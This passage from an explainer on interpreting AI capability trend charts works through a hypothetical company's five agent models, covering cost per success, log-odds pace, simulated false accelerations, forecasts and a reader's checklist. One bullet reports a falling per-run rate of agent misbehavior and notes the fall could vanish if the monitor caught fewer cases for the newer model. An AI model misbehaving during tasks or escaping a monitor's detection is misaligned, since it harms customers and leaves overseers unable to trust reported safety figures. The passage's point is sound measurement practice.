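**One test is to compare the models at the same budget per task.** Model 5 costs 12 times as much per attempt as Model 1. With $6 per task, a customer could run Model 1 twelve times, Model 2 ten times, Model 3 five times, Model 4 twice or Model 5 once. If attempts were independent and the customer could recognize a correct result, the success rates would be 93%, 99%, 98%, 92% and 84%, respectively, and the newest model would be the worst choice. If retrying never helped, the original order would stay the same. The actual results would probably fall between these two cases. Because the company ran each task five times, it can narrow the range by publishing how many tasks each model solved at least once.

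If an average person completes 50% of the tasks and an expert 80%, interpolating between releases puts the agents past the average person around month 10 and past the expert around month 22. Switching the human baseline therefore moves the date of "human level" by about a year, but the change in pace is the same with either baseline.

The company can simulate steady progress by generating artificial scores whose log-odds rise by exactly 0.76 per release, adding the random error expected from 200 independent tasks, and computing the ratio of paces many times. With a start at month 0, about 19% of these data sets would show a false acceleration of at least 25%. Starting at month 6 raises this to 28%, because the early pace then depends on only two models. An analyst who tried both dates and reported the higher ratio would find a false acceleration this large about a third of the time. With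 a start at month 0, under 1% of the data sets would show the pace doubling.

The real ratio of 0.92 is well within the range that steady progress would produce. In the simulation, five models and 200 tasks were also enough to detect a doubling of the pace, but not a 25% change. Ho and colleagues' method had a higher false-alarm rate, 38% for a threshold of twofold acceleration, probably partly because it also chose the date of the break, which made it easier to mistake random variation for acceleration.

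### Testing on later data

Before releasing Model 6, the company should write down what each description of the trend predicts. If the gain shrinks by another 5 points, from 12 to 7, the new model will score 91%. If log-odds rise by another 0.76, it will score 92%. If the percentage reduction in errors grows again, from 43% to about 47%, it will also score about 92%.

So analysts who say progress is slowing, steady or accelerating may all expect nearly the same score. They disagree about units, which Model 6's score can't resolve. A prediction that the gain in log-odds will double implies a different score, 96%. Even that difference would be hard to detect with 200 tasks, because the margin of error around 92% is nearly 4 points in either direction. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would be under 2 points.

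Later data can also reveal a change that no reasonable specification would have predicted. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the leading models in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's capabilities, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. Every specification in a multiverse uses the same past data, so even if they all agree, a new method or a shortage of chips could still make the forecast wrong. Epoch AI combined both checks in its study of acceleration by testing its curves on later results with the data prepared in several ways.

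### What the company can claim

After these checks, the company can defend the following statements:

- The agents' success rate on these tasks rose from 20% to 84% in two years. In log-odds the rise was close to steady, and the data can't establish a modest change of pace.
- The cost per success fell by 31% from Model 1 to Model 2, and then rose until it was nearly three times Model 1's. Matching Model 1's $2.50 would require a price of $2.10 per attempt for Model 5.
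- The measured rate of misbehavior per run fell by 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 64%. There would be no fall at all if the company's monitor caught every case for Model 1 but only 60% of them for Model 5.
- If customers' tasks resemble the test, total cases rose from 40,000 to 720,000. Keeping the total at 40,000 would have required a rate of 1.3 per 1,000 runs instead of 24.

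It can claim that its agents are "improving faster than ever" only if it specifies that it means the rate at which errors disappear. "Cheaper" is wrong for anyone who moves from Model 1 to Model 5, though a customer who needs only Model 2's abilities and can still buy that model pays less per success. "Safer" is reasonable for harm per run and per success, but not for total harm.

### A checklist for reading other people's charts

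**The claim**

- What decision would this chart inform, and does its unit match that decision?
- Is the claim about a level, a difference, a ratio or a change of pace? A change of pace needs the strongest evidence.

**The numbers**

- What are the numerator and the denominator? If the chart shows only a percentage, look for the counts.
- Did the denominator change over the period, for example because use grew or models answered more questions?
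- How many tasks, runs or failures does each point represent, and how wide are the margins of error?

**The scale and baseline**

- Is the axis linear or logarithmic, and does the score have a ceiling? Convert a few points to log-odds or error rates and see whether the shape changes.
- Who were the people in any human baseline, and what time, tools and pay did they have?

**The period and the models**

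- Why does the chart start where it does? Cover the first point, then the last, and look again.
- Who chose the models, and which ones are missing?
- Did the tasks, the grader, the budget or the testing software change partway through?

**The robustness**

- How many other specifications did the analysts try, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
- Which single choice moves the answer most, and does it change the question or only the method?
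- How often would steady progress produce a pattern like this?
- What result from the next model would count against the claim?

If the chart's publisher doesn't answer most of these questions, treat the direction of the trend as tentative and ignore its exact rate.
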